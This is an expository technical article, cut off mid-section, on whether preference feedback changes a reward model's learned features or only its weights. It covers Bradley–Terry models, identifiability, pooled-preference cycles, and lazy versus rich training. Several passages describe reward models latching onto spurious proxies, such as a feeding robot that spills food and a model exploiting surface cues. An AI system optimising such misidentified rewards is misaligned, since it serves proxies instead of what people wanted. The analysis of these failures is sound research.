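# Does preference feedback shape a reward model's features, or only the weights on them?

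## Reward models, features and weights

A reward model is trained on human judgements to give a numerical score to a response or behaviour. Engineers build one when they can recognise good work but cannot write a formula for it. People compare two attempts at the same task and pick the better one, and engineers fit the reward model to those choices. They then use its scores to train another system, such as a chatbot or a robot. For language models, this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers can also use the scores to choose among several answers sampled from a language model, keeping the one that scores highest.

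Preference feedback records which of two options an annotator judged better, but not why. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert lists what a reward model compresses into one number: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, but also the annotator's culture and the interface in which the annotator made the choice. A feature is any measurable property of a response or behaviour that a reward can depend on. Feedback may create these features, or it may only decide how much each one counts, because designers or a language model's pretraining had already settled them before the first comparison.

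### From comparisons to a score

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave an early demonstration of learning a reward model from human preferences with deep neural networks, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained simulated robots and game-playing agents without access to a reward function. Such agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which would have taken a person far too long to score. Instead, contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better clip, taking three to five seconds per pair. A neural network fitted to their choices supplied the agents' reward. The human judgements covered less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environments, and a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of judgements.

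Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives every option a positive strength p, and sets the probability that a judge prefers A to B at p_A / (p_A + p_B). Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a textbook chapter, shows how rewards come in: write each strength as e^r, where r is the reward, then divide the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_A). The result is

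P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Training looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. In practice that means minimising, on average over all the pairs,

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected) )

with x for the prompt and y for an answer to it. The loss is log 2, about 0.693, when both answers get the same score. It falls towards zero as the chosen answer pulls ahead, and it keeps growing if the rejected answer does.

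The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 5 to every score doesn't change its predictions, so a reward has no natural zero, and Christiano and colleagues set the average of theirs to zero. They also assumed a 10% chance that any given answer was random, because people misclick at a fairly steady rate, whereas the formula implies that errors disappear as one option becomes much better than the other.

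### Features and weights

The division of labour in the title question is easiest to see when the reward is a weighted sum:

r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y)

Here φ, the feature map, turns a prompt and an answer into a list of feature values. The weights w fix how much each feature adds to the reward or takes from it. Suppose that φ measures two things, accuracy and length, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and that w = (2, 1). Answer A is accurate and short, with accuracy 1 and length 0.2. Answer B is wrong and long, with accuracy 0 and length 1.0. Then

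r(A) = 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.2 = 2.2
r(B) = 2 × 0 + 1 × 1.0 = 1.0

The difference is 1.2, so the model predicts that a rater will choose A with probability σ(1.2), or about 0.77. The loss on that pair is 0.26 if the rater chooses A and 1.46 if the rater chooses B. If the rater chooses B, the next training step moves weight from accuracy towards length. With w = (1, 2), the same two answers would score 1.4 and 2.0, and the probability for A would drop to 0.35, so feedback can reverse the ranking without changing φ.

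Training only the weights w cannot make the reward depend on anything φ leaves out. If an answer C is exactly as accurate and as short as A but insults the reader, it has the same feature values as A, so its reward equals A's under every w. Even if a million raters chose A over C, the loss on each pair would stay at 0.693.

### Where the feature map comes from

In robotics, designers have usually written the features, φ, by hand as functions of a robot's path. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) describes this as standard practice, in which the features stay constant and people's answers set only the weights. Its driving simulator has four such features, for staying in lane, keeping speed, heading and avoiding collisions. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (2023) supplies 30 and calls the choice of φ "crucial".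 The judges in that study were programs whose preferences depended on some of the same 30 features, so the features could express a correct reward, which is not guaranteed with human judges.

For a language model, engineers start from a base model instead of writing a list like this. A base model is a language model pretrained on large amounts of text and often also tuned to follow instructions. For any text it computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents the text internally. The default design that Lambert describes multiplies the hidden state at the last token by a vector of weights to get a single score. That small final layer is the reward head, and the layers below it, taken from the base model, are the backbone. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) writes the reward as this same product, which is w · φ again with the backbone as φ,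 but now there are thousands of features and they have no names. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting reward models, accordingly uses the head's weight vector as the axis for measuring how much each internal component contributes to the score.

One option is to freeze the backbone and train only the head. *OR Else* (2026) reports a small example, which used a frozen Llama-3.2-1B, a head with about a million parameters, and 8,000 preference pairs. The trained model ordered 60–61% of its own training pairs correctly, compared with 50% by chance. This result is little evidence about larger frozen backbones, because this one was small and compressed. Rather than computing a plain weighted sum, the head had a hidden layer of 512 units, each of which is in effect a new feature that feedback built from the frozen ones. So even with a frozen backbone, whether feedback shapes features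 or only weights depends on where one draws the line between them.

More often, engineers train the backbone along with the head, which Huo and colleagues call the typical arrangement. Each comparison then adjusts φ as well as w. Many teams use LoRA, which leaves the original weight matrices fixed and adds a small low-rank change to each. Training the backbone may still change the representation very little, which theorists call lazy training. In rich training, the representation reorganises for the task. In the simplified networks of *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026), the initial weights control which occurs.

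Hybrids are common enough to cause confusion. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) adds designer-written features to the output of a LoRA-tuned text encoder, along with interaction terms between the two. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) takes its features from a frozen backbone that an earlier round of Bradley–Terry training had already adapted, so feedback had shaped those features before the backbone was frozen.

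### Expressible, readable and used

Much of the disagreement over whether preference feedback shapes a reward model's features or only the weights on them comes from using "feature" in different senses. A feature is expressible if some setting of the trainable parameters would make the reward depend on it. It is readable if a linear function can recover it from the model's representation before feedback training. It is used if changing it alone changes the trained model's score.

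Researchers test for readability with a probe, a simple linear classifier fitted to a model's hidden states while the model's parameters stay fixed. They then measure its accuracy on examples not used to fit it. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) applied a probe to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the model worked through mathematics problems. The probe used hidden states averaged over each solution and compressed to 50 numbers. At every layer, it distinguished correct from incorrect reasoning about 80% of the time, before any reward model had been trained on those states.

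A feature can be expressible but not readable. Suppose a representation has one entry that is 1 if the question is in French and another that is 1 if the answer is in French, and raters want the two languages to match. No weighted sum of the entries can capture this. The scores of the two matching cases (0, 0 and 1, 1) always add up to the same total as the scores of the two mismatched ones (0, 1 and 1, 0), so both matches can never score higher than both mismatches. A network with one more trainable layer can compute the match easily. Real language models very probably represent something this simple in a readable form already, but the structure, known as exclusive or (XOR), is general. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) uses it to build a "difficult" feature, alongside an "easy" one that a single linear layer can extract.

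*Claim Laundering* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite gap, a readable feature that the output barely uses. It studied decision models, which choose an agent's next action and are not reward models, though the same test applies to reward models. In a simulated shop, the model must decide whether to buy, given a log of the agent's clicks and the current page. Sometimes a click failed, and the page shows the required option still unselected. A probe on the hidden state of one model, decider-4b, separated failed from successful clicks perfectly. Yet changing only the page moved the log-probability of buying by 0.02, while adding the failed click to the log moved it by 3.71. A classifier that read the raw text did as well as the probe, and the probes ran on models after training, which is later than the strict definition of readable requires. Still, the information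 was available in the hidden state, and the decision hardly depended on it.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) found a related problem in older language systems. They trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one encoder with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for an encoder trained on mixed tenses. Much of this information came from pretrained word vectors. In a related comparison, the probe's accuracy fell from about 84% to 60% when training started from random vectors instead.

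A reward model may still use a feature that a linear probe fails to detect. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) points out that in image classifiers, a cue can become almost undetectable by a linear probe and still affect the decision, because its effects may survive in non-linear form or in later computation. A model's use of a feature can also change while the representation stays the same. For example, *BiasReducer* (2026) edits only the reward head, until the score no longer correlates linearly with the paper's measure of an unwanted attribute.

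Scores alone are not enough to determine which features a reward model uses. In an example from Huo and colleagues, a reward model gives 1.23 to a short, correct answer about mitochondria and −0.92 to a long, muddled one. A rater would want the same ranking, but the model might be rewarding correctness, brevity, or both. To find out, researchers have to vary one property while holding the other constant.

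The answer to the title question depends on which of these senses is meant. Feedback never changes which features are expressible, because the designers' list of features or their choice of what to train fixes that in advance. The expressible features are roughly the readable ones for a frozen backbone with a linear head, but a far larger set for a backbone trained throughout. By definition, feedback cannot change which features were readable before training, though it may well change which are readable afterwards if the backbone is trainable. The empirical dispute is over whether it does, and by how much. Feedback shapes which features the score uses in every set-up, even if only through the weights.

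### Three positions

Some researchers hold that features come first and feedback only weights them. Much of their argument concerns how much data it takes to learn features. In robotics, *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) notes that some methods need a reward that is linear in predefined features, while less structured ones need a "tremendous amount of data". For language models, the argument is that pretraining uses far more data than feedback does. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) argues that the backbone's general representations come from vast text corpora while the head's weights come entirely from the preference data, so it updates only the head. It also cites earlier findings that retraining just the last layer can make a network more robust. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) gets strong reward models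 for images and text by training only a linear head on frozen representations, although the choice of training comparisons still affected which signals the head picked up. These results show that a reward model can perform well without feedback shaping its features, but they don't rule out that feedback could have produced better ones.

Others hold that feedback shapes features. The natural evidence for this view is the work of Christiano and colleagues, who trained on Atari games without hand-engineered features, and on behaviours for which it is hard to see what a hand-written reward would contain. In a more controlled case, Katz and colleagues started with four driving features and added the output of a small neural network, trained on each driver's own comparisons, as a fifth. Prediction on new comparisons improved for 14 of 15 drivers, by between 2% and 21%. Feedback did produce a feature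 here, but the researchers had picked the network's four inputs (lane position, distance to the other car, heading and speed), which limited what that feature could represent.

The remaining position is that pretraining makes some features easier to learn than others, and feedback determines which of them the score uses. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from two different base models on identical comparisons and found different leanings, which narrowed as the amount of feedback grew. Simpler experiments support the mechanism. Hermann and Lampinen found that when two features predicted the label equally well, their networks came to represent mainly the one that had been easier to decode before training. An easy feature could even crowd out a harder one that predicted the label better. Freezing the representation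 does not seem to prevent this preference for easy features. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), new classifiers trained on top of networks that had learned both an easy and a hard feature relied strongly on the easy one whenever both were highly predictive. The position's weakness is that it can accommodate almost any result unless researchers measure, before training starts, how easy each feature is to learn.

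In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) rewarded the small language model GPT-2 for responding to a target feature of the prompt, while a spurious feature usually appeared alongside it. They first computed how compactly a probe could learn to detect each feature. Then they varied the share of training examples in which the spurious feature appeared alone, which showed that it did not reliably predict reward. For three target features of increasing difficulty, the model needed shares of 1%, 5% and 50% before it stopped relying on the spurious feature. GPT-2 was the model being trained with rewards, not the reward model, so the figures do not transfer, but the pattern bears directly on what more feedback can fix. If a reward model ignores a property that its set-up can express but that is hard to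 read, more comparisons can correct this, provided that enough of them separate the property from the easier one the model has been using instead. More comparisons will not help if the set-up cannot express the property, in which case someone has to add the feature or unfreeze the backbone.

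## What comparisons can teach when the features are fixed

With φ fixed, fitting a reward model is an old statistical problem. In 1973, Springall wrote an option's ability in the Bradley–Terry model as a linear combination of features, according to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024). Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) study the same set-up for language models in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, taking φ as known and estimating only the weights.

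A reward model can learn weights from comparisons fairly efficiently. With d features and n comparisons, the squared error of the best estimator shrinks like d/n. If only k of the features matter, it shrinks like k log(d/k)/n. For 4,096 features of which 20 matter, the numerator falls from 4,096 to about 106, ignoring constants. But the model can't learn some things from any number of comparisons.

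### Responses with the same feature values

If φ gives two answers the same values, as it did for A and the insulting answer C in the previous section, their rewards are equal under every w, so the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. Replacing the weighted sum with a neural network on top of φ doesn't help, because the network receives the same input for both answers and so returns the same reward. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, make this point about robots with incomplete feature sets.

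The error spreads to other comparisons. Suppose raters prefer A to the wrong answer B 90% of the time, but prefer the insulting C to B only 50% of the time. Since A and C have the same reward, the model must give them the same probability of being preferred to B. If the data contain equal numbers of the two comparisons, the best fit is 70%, which is too low for A and too high for C.

The choice of training pairs also limits what comparisons can teach. Only feature differences enter the loss, so comparisons can't teach anything about a feature that never differs within a pair. If both answers in every training pair are in the same language, the loss is the same for every weight on language. Yao and colleagues' error measure accordingly excludes any error in w that doesn't affect the compared pairs. More varied pairs would remove this limit, but they couldn't distinguish two answers to which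 φ gives the same features.

### When a feature is missing

A missing feature passes its influence to whatever correlates with it. Suppose a rater always prefers the polite reply. Each pair contains one polite and one rude reply, one of them long and the other short, and the longer reply is the polite one in 80% of pairs. φ records only length, as 1 for long and 0 for short. The difference in reward between the long and the short reply is then the single weight w, and the average loss is

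−0.8 log σ(w) − 0.2 log(1 − σ(w))

Setting the derivative to zero gives σ(w) = 0.8, so w = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. Given a long, rude reply and a short, polite one, the model predicts an 80% chance that the rater will choose the rude one, though the rater would never choose it.

This does not show up in the training figures. The loss falls from 0.693 to 0.500, and the model orders 80% of pairs correctly, including new pairs from the same source. More data only makes the estimate of w more precise, reducing its standard error from 0.25 with 100 pairs to 0.025 with 10,000. On pairs from a setting where the longer reply is polite only 20% of the time, the model's accuracy drops to 20% and its loss rises to 1.33, nearly twice that of a coin toss.

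At the best-fitting weights, each feature's average value across the chosen replies equals the average that the model predicts. If chosen replies are longer on average than rejected ones, a model whose only feature is length must give it a positive weight, whatever the reason for the difference.

Adding politeness to φ solves the problem if the data separate it from length. Suppose, more realistically, that the rater picks the rude reply by mistake 5% of the time, regardless of length. With length as the only feature, its fitted weight is about 1.21. With both features, the weight on politeness is ln 19, or about 2.94, and the weight on length is exactly 0. The data can separate the two features because the shorter reply is polite in 20% of pairs. If the longer reply were polite in every pair, the comparisons would determine only the sum of the two weights.

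Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, produced this failure in a simulation where a robot arm feeds a patient with a spoon. A programmed reward supplied the preferences. When the reward network's input included the food, a robot trained on its scores succeeded in 97.3% of trials. When the researchers removed the food from the input, success fell to 4.0%. The network gave extra weight to the distance between spoon and mouth, and to joint and action values that had no bearing on the true reward, so the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. The task was still possible, because a robot trained on the true reward succeeded in 99.0% of trials without observing the food. Tien and colleagues also found such failures in networks that had all the information they needed.

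Preference data for language models have the same weakness. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) traces it to the label, which doesn't record which dimension decided the choice, so the model has to rely on patterns across similar examples. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to exploit surface cues because they predict the chosen response in its training data, the public dataset Skywork-Reward-Preference v0.2. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* adds people's written reasons to their choices, because rewards learned from the choices alone often fail when a correlation disappears or reverses. A large reward model probably has the better feature in some form, but until training picks that feature up, the fit has the same weakness.

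### One reward, many pairs of features and weights

Suppose now that φ leaves nothing out, and that the aim is to work out from the comparisons which features a rater cares about. A model is identifiable, in the definition of *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), if infinite, exhaustive samples from it would be enough to recover its parameters. Features and weights together fail this test. Take any invertible matrix A, and replace φ with Aφ and w with (A⁻¹)ᵀw. The new reward is

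((A⁻¹)ᵀw) · (Aφ) = wᵀA⁻¹Aφ = w · φ

so every score, every predicted choice and every loss stays the same.

In the previous section's example, the features were accuracy and length, with weights (2, 1). We can instead use accuracy plus length and accuracy minus length, with weights (1.5, 0.5). Answer A, with accuracy 1 and length 0.2, then has feature values 1.2 and 0.8, and its reward is 1.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 2.2, as before. The reward is unchanged for every other answer too, so no comparison can show which description is right. We could even choose the new features so that the first is the whole reward, with a weight of 1, and all the other weights are 0.

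This matters for interpreting what a model has learned. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, prove the same result for a reward model that combines several basis directions with different weights for different people. They point out that a change of basis can give the similarity between a basis direction and a named concept any value without altering the model's predictions, so they interpret only the combined directions, which don't depend on the choice of basis. Where they need separate axes, they use varimax, a standard statistical rotation that picks a basis by convention rather than because the comparisons favour it.

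The ambiguity is harmless when designers write φ by hand, because they know what each entry measures. Comparisons can then determine w if the pairs vary enough. When nobody has named the features, only the reward function has a definite meaning.

Changing the basis can still affect training, even though it leaves the set of possible rewards unchanged. If an engineer multiplies one feature by 10, each step of gradient descent initially changes that feature's contribution to the reward 100 times as much, because the gradient on the weight is 10 times larger and each unit of weight has 10 times the effect on the reward. If training stops early, the reward model may therefore use different features depending on the basis.

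### What several raters reveal

Comparisons from several people reveal more, provided that the data record who made each choice. Let P be a matrix with a row for each person and a column for each response, where each entry is that person's reward for that response. If everyone's reward depends on the same d features, then

P = WΦ

where each row of W holds one person's weights and each column of Φ holds one response's feature values. The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of its rows in which no row is a mixture (a weighted sum) of the others. Every row of P is a mixture of the d rows of Φ, so the rank of P is at most d.

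The rewards below use the accuracy and length example, with three people who weight the two features differently.

| Weights (accuracy, length) | A: accurate, short | C: accurate, short, insulting | B: wrong, long | D: accurate, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| (1, 2) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| (1, 1) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The third row is one third of the sum of the first two, so the rank is 2. Adding more people would leave the rank at 2 as long as they cared only about accuracy and length. A person who scored C below A would raise it to 3, because every combination of the existing rows gives A and C the same score. We can therefore use the rank to count the features that people's rewards depend on, even if nobody can name them.

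Real comparisons don't supply P directly. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) notes that a Bradley–Terry reward is identifiable only up to an additive constant. People usually compare answers to the same prompt, so each person's rewards have an unknown constant for every prompt. Subtracting each person's average reward over the answers to a prompt removes these constants. The equation still holds if we centre the rows of Φ in the same way, so the argument also applies to centred rewards and features.

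If people's weights vary in all d directions and the centred features are independent, the rows of P span the same space as the rows of Φ. Any other set of d features that explains P must span that space too, so it equals AΦ for some invertible A, with weights WA⁻¹. Comparisons from many raters can therefore reveal the space that the features span, but not the individual features. One person's comparisons, or comparisons pooled into one reward, give a single row, which reveals one function in that space.

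*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) builds a reward model on this factorisation. Each person compares only a few pairs, and the low rank lets the method fill in the rest from other people's choices. There are too many possible responses to list as columns, so the method computes the basis rewards from a language model's hidden state. When the backbone is frozen and the layer on top is linear, the recovered space must lie in the span of the pretrained features. Raters' comparisons can then show which few combinations of those features matter, but they can't add a feature from outside the span.

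*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) uses the same structure but also trains the shared features. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies it to a reward that changes over time, rather than to a group of people. Each time step has its own column, and the method searches for the lowest-rank matrix that fits the observed behaviour.

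Existing datasets may not contain enough information to learn personal weights. Eldagla and colleagues tested two datasets that record who made each choice, PRISM and Community Alignment, and found that fitting personal weights did not reliably improve prediction. In effect, their method learned one set of weights for everyone. It did recover personal preferences that they had added to the data, but the original data could still contain weaker ones.

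### When pooled choices form a cycle

Pooling raters who disagree creates a further problem, because their combined choices may not fit any single reward. Suppose three equal groups of raters rank three responses as 1 > 2 > 3, 2 > 3 > 1 and 3 > 1 > 2. The result is a Condorcet cycle, in which two thirds of raters prefer 1 to 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1.

Most earlier work on such cycles in RLHF assumed a fixed list of responses. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) observe that a reward model scores responses through φ, so φ determines which responses the model can distinguish. They use a cycle with the same two-thirds majorities. If φ merges responses 1 and 3, the model has to predict 50% for that pair, although only a third of raters prefer 1 to 3. If φ separates all three responses, matching each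 majority requires a reward difference of ln 2, so the differences around the cycle would have to total 3 ln 2, or about 2.08. But score differences around a cycle always add up to zero, so no reward function fits all three majorities.

They prove that any reward model's excess loss, its loss beyond that of a perfect predictor of the pooled choices, is the sum of two terms. The embedding loss measures the information that φ discards by merging responses. The agreement cost measures how far the reward is from the pooled choices as they appear through φ. As φ becomes finer, the embedding loss falls, while a lower bound on the agreement cost rises. In tests with sentence encoders on joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgements of chatbot dialogues, increasing the dimension lowered the embedding loss and raised the agreement cost. The total was often lowest at an intermediate dimension.

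Dong and colleagues conclude that a richer representation can hurt, but if φ only becomes finer, the lowest achievable total loss cannot rise, because every reward that was possible before is still possible. In the three-response example, the best reward gives all three the same score under either φ. The excess loss is about 0.057 per pair in both cases, but it moves from the embedding loss to the agreement cost. When the total does rise, the cause must be how the reward was fitted or some restriction on it. The analysis does show that a finer representation can reveal disagreement where there had seemed to be ignorance. One score cannot resolve that disagreement, but separate rewards can, since each group's ranking is consistent. If each group scores its three responses 1, 0 and −1, the three rows of the score matrix add up to zero, so the matrix has rank 2 and two shared features with personal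 weights are enough.

### What a larger network changes

An obvious objection is that modern reward models have enough features. A large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded, closed domain as closely as one likes. Dong and colleagues use this result to show that, under mild conditions, a network can separate any two responses that differ by more than a chosen amount.

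A language model's hidden states may already separate two different responses. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that the usual transformer design almost surely gives different texts different hidden states at the last token, and that training preserves this. They ran billions of tests on six language models and found no two texts with the same state. Rounding to reduced precision can break the guarantee. *Transformers need glasses!* (2024) shows that some long, nearly identical sequences have final states too close for a computer's number format to distinguish. Apart from such cases, φ rarely gives two different responses exactly the same features.

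However, a linear head may be unable to fit the choices even when the states are separate. With d features, it can fit every possible pattern of choices on at most d pairs. The hidden state that Eldagla and colleagues use has 4,096 entries, so for any 4,097 pairs there is some pattern of choices that no w reproduces. The matching-languages example in the previous section was a small case of this. A large non-linear head or a trainable backbone removes this restriction, so the reply overcomes the first limit as long as the input contains the relevant information.

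A larger network only partly solves the problem of missing features. It can represent politeness, and doing so helps it fit the 20% of pairs in which the shorter reply is polite. If the polite reply were always the longer one, a reward for either politeness or length would fit the data equally well, whatever the network's size. A larger network also cannot fit cyclic preferences, because it still gives each response a single score.

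The reply does not resolve the non-identifiability of features and weights. A larger network can represent more reward functions, but comparisons still identify only the function, not how the network divides it into features and weights. The ambiguity is in fact greater in a network with a non-linear head. A linear head's weights can undo multiplication of the features by any invertible matrix, whereas a sufficiently flexible non-linear head can undo any invertible function applied to them.

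Scores alone cannot always show whether feedback changed a reward model's features or only its weights. Suppose training changes the reward from w₀ · φ to w₁ · φ. This can be described as new weights on the old features. For some invertible matrix A, the new reward also equals w₀ · (Aφ), which is the old weights on new features. But if the new reward is not a weighted sum of the original features, no change of weights can account for it, so training must have changed the features.

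## When training on comparisons changes the features: mathematical results

Even when engineers train the backbone, the hidden state used as φ may hardly change, because a large network can often fit new data with a tiny adjustment to each of its parameters. Theorists have worked out when this happens in simple networks and how pretraining affects it. Most of their theorems are about networks that learn to predict numbers, not comparisons, so applying them to reward models takes some care.

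### Lazy and rich training

Let θ stand for all the trainable parameters and θ₀ for their starting values. If training moves the parameters only slightly, the score is approximately

r_θ(x, y) ≈ r_θ₀(x, y) + (θ − θ₀) · ∇r_θ₀(x, y)

The gradient ∇r_θ₀ lists how fast the score would change with each parameter. It is evaluated at the starting parameters, so it acts as a fixed feature map, with θ − θ₀ as the weights. Training is lazy if this linear approximation stays accurate throughout. In rich training, the gradients change along with the representation. Theorists often track this change with the neural tangent kernel, which measures the similarity of two inputs by the dot product of their gradients. The kernel stays constant in lazy training.

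For a reward model with score w · h, where h is the hidden state, the gradient is h with respect to the head's weights and w · ∂h/∂θ with respect to each backbone parameter θ. Lazy training of the whole model only reweights these gradients, which are fixed before the first comparison. It can still produce a reward that is not a weighted sum of the original hidden-state entries, which training a head on a frozen backbone cannot do. Whether this counts as changing the features or only the weights on them depends on whether φ means the hidden state or the gradient.

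The size of the initial weights largely determines whether training is lazy. In a network with the score v × w × x, w × x is the feature and v is the head. Suppose both weights start at the same value and fitting the data requires their product to rise by 1. If they start at 10, the product must rise from 100 to 101, so each weight ends at about 10.05 and the feature changes by 0.5%. If they start at 0.1, the product must rise from 0.01 to 1.01, so each weight ends at about 1.005 and the feature grows tenfold.

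The relative size of the two layers' starting weights also matters, because gradient descent in very small steps keeps w² − v² constant. If the feature weight w starts at 10, the head weight v starts at 0, and their product has to reach 1, then v rises to about 0.1 while w moves by only 0.0005, so the head does nearly all the learning. If the starting values are swapped, the feature does nearly all the learning. *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) lists both effects among earlier findings, along with the effect of the initial weights' effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions they contain.

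*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) explains that whether training is lazy or rich in very wide networks depends on how the initial scale, the learning rate and the width are related. Under the standard normalisation, the parameters of an infinitely wide network barely move and training is lazy. Other ways of scaling the weights and learning rate preserve rich training at any width.

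The difference affects what a network can learn from limited data. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, trained two-layer networks to judge whether two vectors were the same, a general form of the earlier example of matching languages. Rich networks developed hidden units specialised for the task. Some of these units applied opposite weights to the two vectors, so that equal vectors cancelled out. Rich networks generalised to new vectors after seeing relatively few, regardless of how many entries each vector had. Lazy networks could also learn the task, but the number of different vectors they needed grew, at worst, with the square of the number of entries. Both kinds of network started from random weights, whereas a reward model starts from a pretrained network.

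### How pretraining sets the cost of a feature

*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* adds the pretraining stage. Its theorems concern diagonal linear networks, which predict β · x and build each coefficient from products of weights in two layers:

β_d = v⁺_d w⁺_d − v⁻_d w⁻_d

The network first learns a pretraining task by gradient descent on squared error. The researchers then reset every β_d to zero but keep the pretrained first-layer weights, set the second-layer weights to a chosen size γ, and train on a new task until the network fits it exactly. For the weights before pretraining, c sets the overall size and λ sets the balance between layers, from −1 (second layer larger) to 1 (first layer larger).

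When there are fewer examples than coefficients, many choices of β fit the new data exactly. Theorem 4.1 in the paper identifies the one the network reaches. It is the one with the lowest total cost, where the cost of each coefficient is

q(β_d) = (K_d / 4) × [1 − √(1 + ζ²) + ζ arcsinh ζ], with ζ = 2β_d / K_d

K_d = 2c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (b_d / c)²)) + γ²

Here b_d is the same feature's coefficient after pretraining. Pretraining enters the formula only through K_d, and a larger K_d lowers the penalty for using the feature.

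In an example with c = 0.01, λ = 0 and γ = 0, the new task needs a coefficient of 1 on the feature. If the coefficient was also 1 in pretraining, K_d is about 2.02 and the penalty is about 0.23. If pretraining did not use the feature, K_d is 0.04 and the penalty is about 1.81, nearly eight times as large.

The penalty matters when more than one set of coefficients fits the data. Suppose that these two features have the same value in every training example, so that the data determine only the sum of their coefficients, which is 1. The slope of the penalty is ½ arcsinh ζ, so the total penalty is lowest when ζ is the same for both features, which makes their coefficients proportional to K_d. The pretrained feature gets 0.98 and the unused one 0.02. But if the data separate the two and only the unused feature predicts the target, the network gives it a coefficient of 1 despite the higher penalty.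 In this model, pretraining lowers the penalty on some features but doesn't prevent the network from using others. Cruz and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2.

The paper describes the possible outcomes with two measures. The first, the ℓ-order, is how fast the penalty on a coefficient grows with its size. At an order of 2, doubling a coefficient quadruples its penalty, so spreading the coefficient over several features reduces the total penalty. At an order of 1, doubling a coefficient only doubles its penalty, so spreading doesn't reduce the total and the network tends to use few features. The paper calls the first case lazy and the second rich, after the kinds of training that produce them. The second measure is dependence on pretraining. At −1, doubling a feature's pretraining coefficient halves its penalty, and at 0 it makes no difference.

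| Regime | Cost of a coefficient | Settings that lead there | Task on which it did best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, independent of pretraining | Proportional to its size | λ near −1, γ near 0 | One that uses none of the pretrained features |
| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | Proportional to its square, divided by the size of the pretraining coefficient | c near 0, λ near 1 | One that uses all the pretrained features |
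| Lazy, independent of pretraining | Proportional to its square | Very large c or γ | None of the three tested |
| Rich, dependent on pretraining | In between | Intermediate λ, small c and γ | One that uses a few of the pretrained features |

The order and the dependence on pretraining always add up to between 1 and 2, so no setting gives the full benefit of both. Full dependence (−1) requires an order of 2, and an order of 1 requires no dependence. The balance can differ between features of the same network. In the worked example, the pretrained feature has an order of 1.89 and a dependence of −0.88, so it is nearly lazy. The unused feature has an order of 1.27 and no dependence, so it is much closer to rich.

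Some of these predictions held in a deeper network. The researchers pretrained an image classifier on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on the other two, repeating this for fifty random splits. Fine-tuned networks generalised better when the earlier layers had smaller initial weights, and worse when all the initial weights were larger. Smaller final-layer weights at the start of fine-tuning helped at intermediate sample sizes. The size of these final-layer weights, γ in the theory, corresponds to the initial size of a reward head's weights.

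The theory is limited in what it can show about whether feedback creates features, because the features in a diagonal linear network are the entries of the input. Training can make the network use an entry that it ignored after pretraining, but training cannot build a new function of several entries.

### Learning a feature that pretraining left out

Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, study a network that can build such functions. They start from a problem that Kumar and colleagues described in 2022, which is that training all the layers at once can distort the pretrained features and so harm generalisation.

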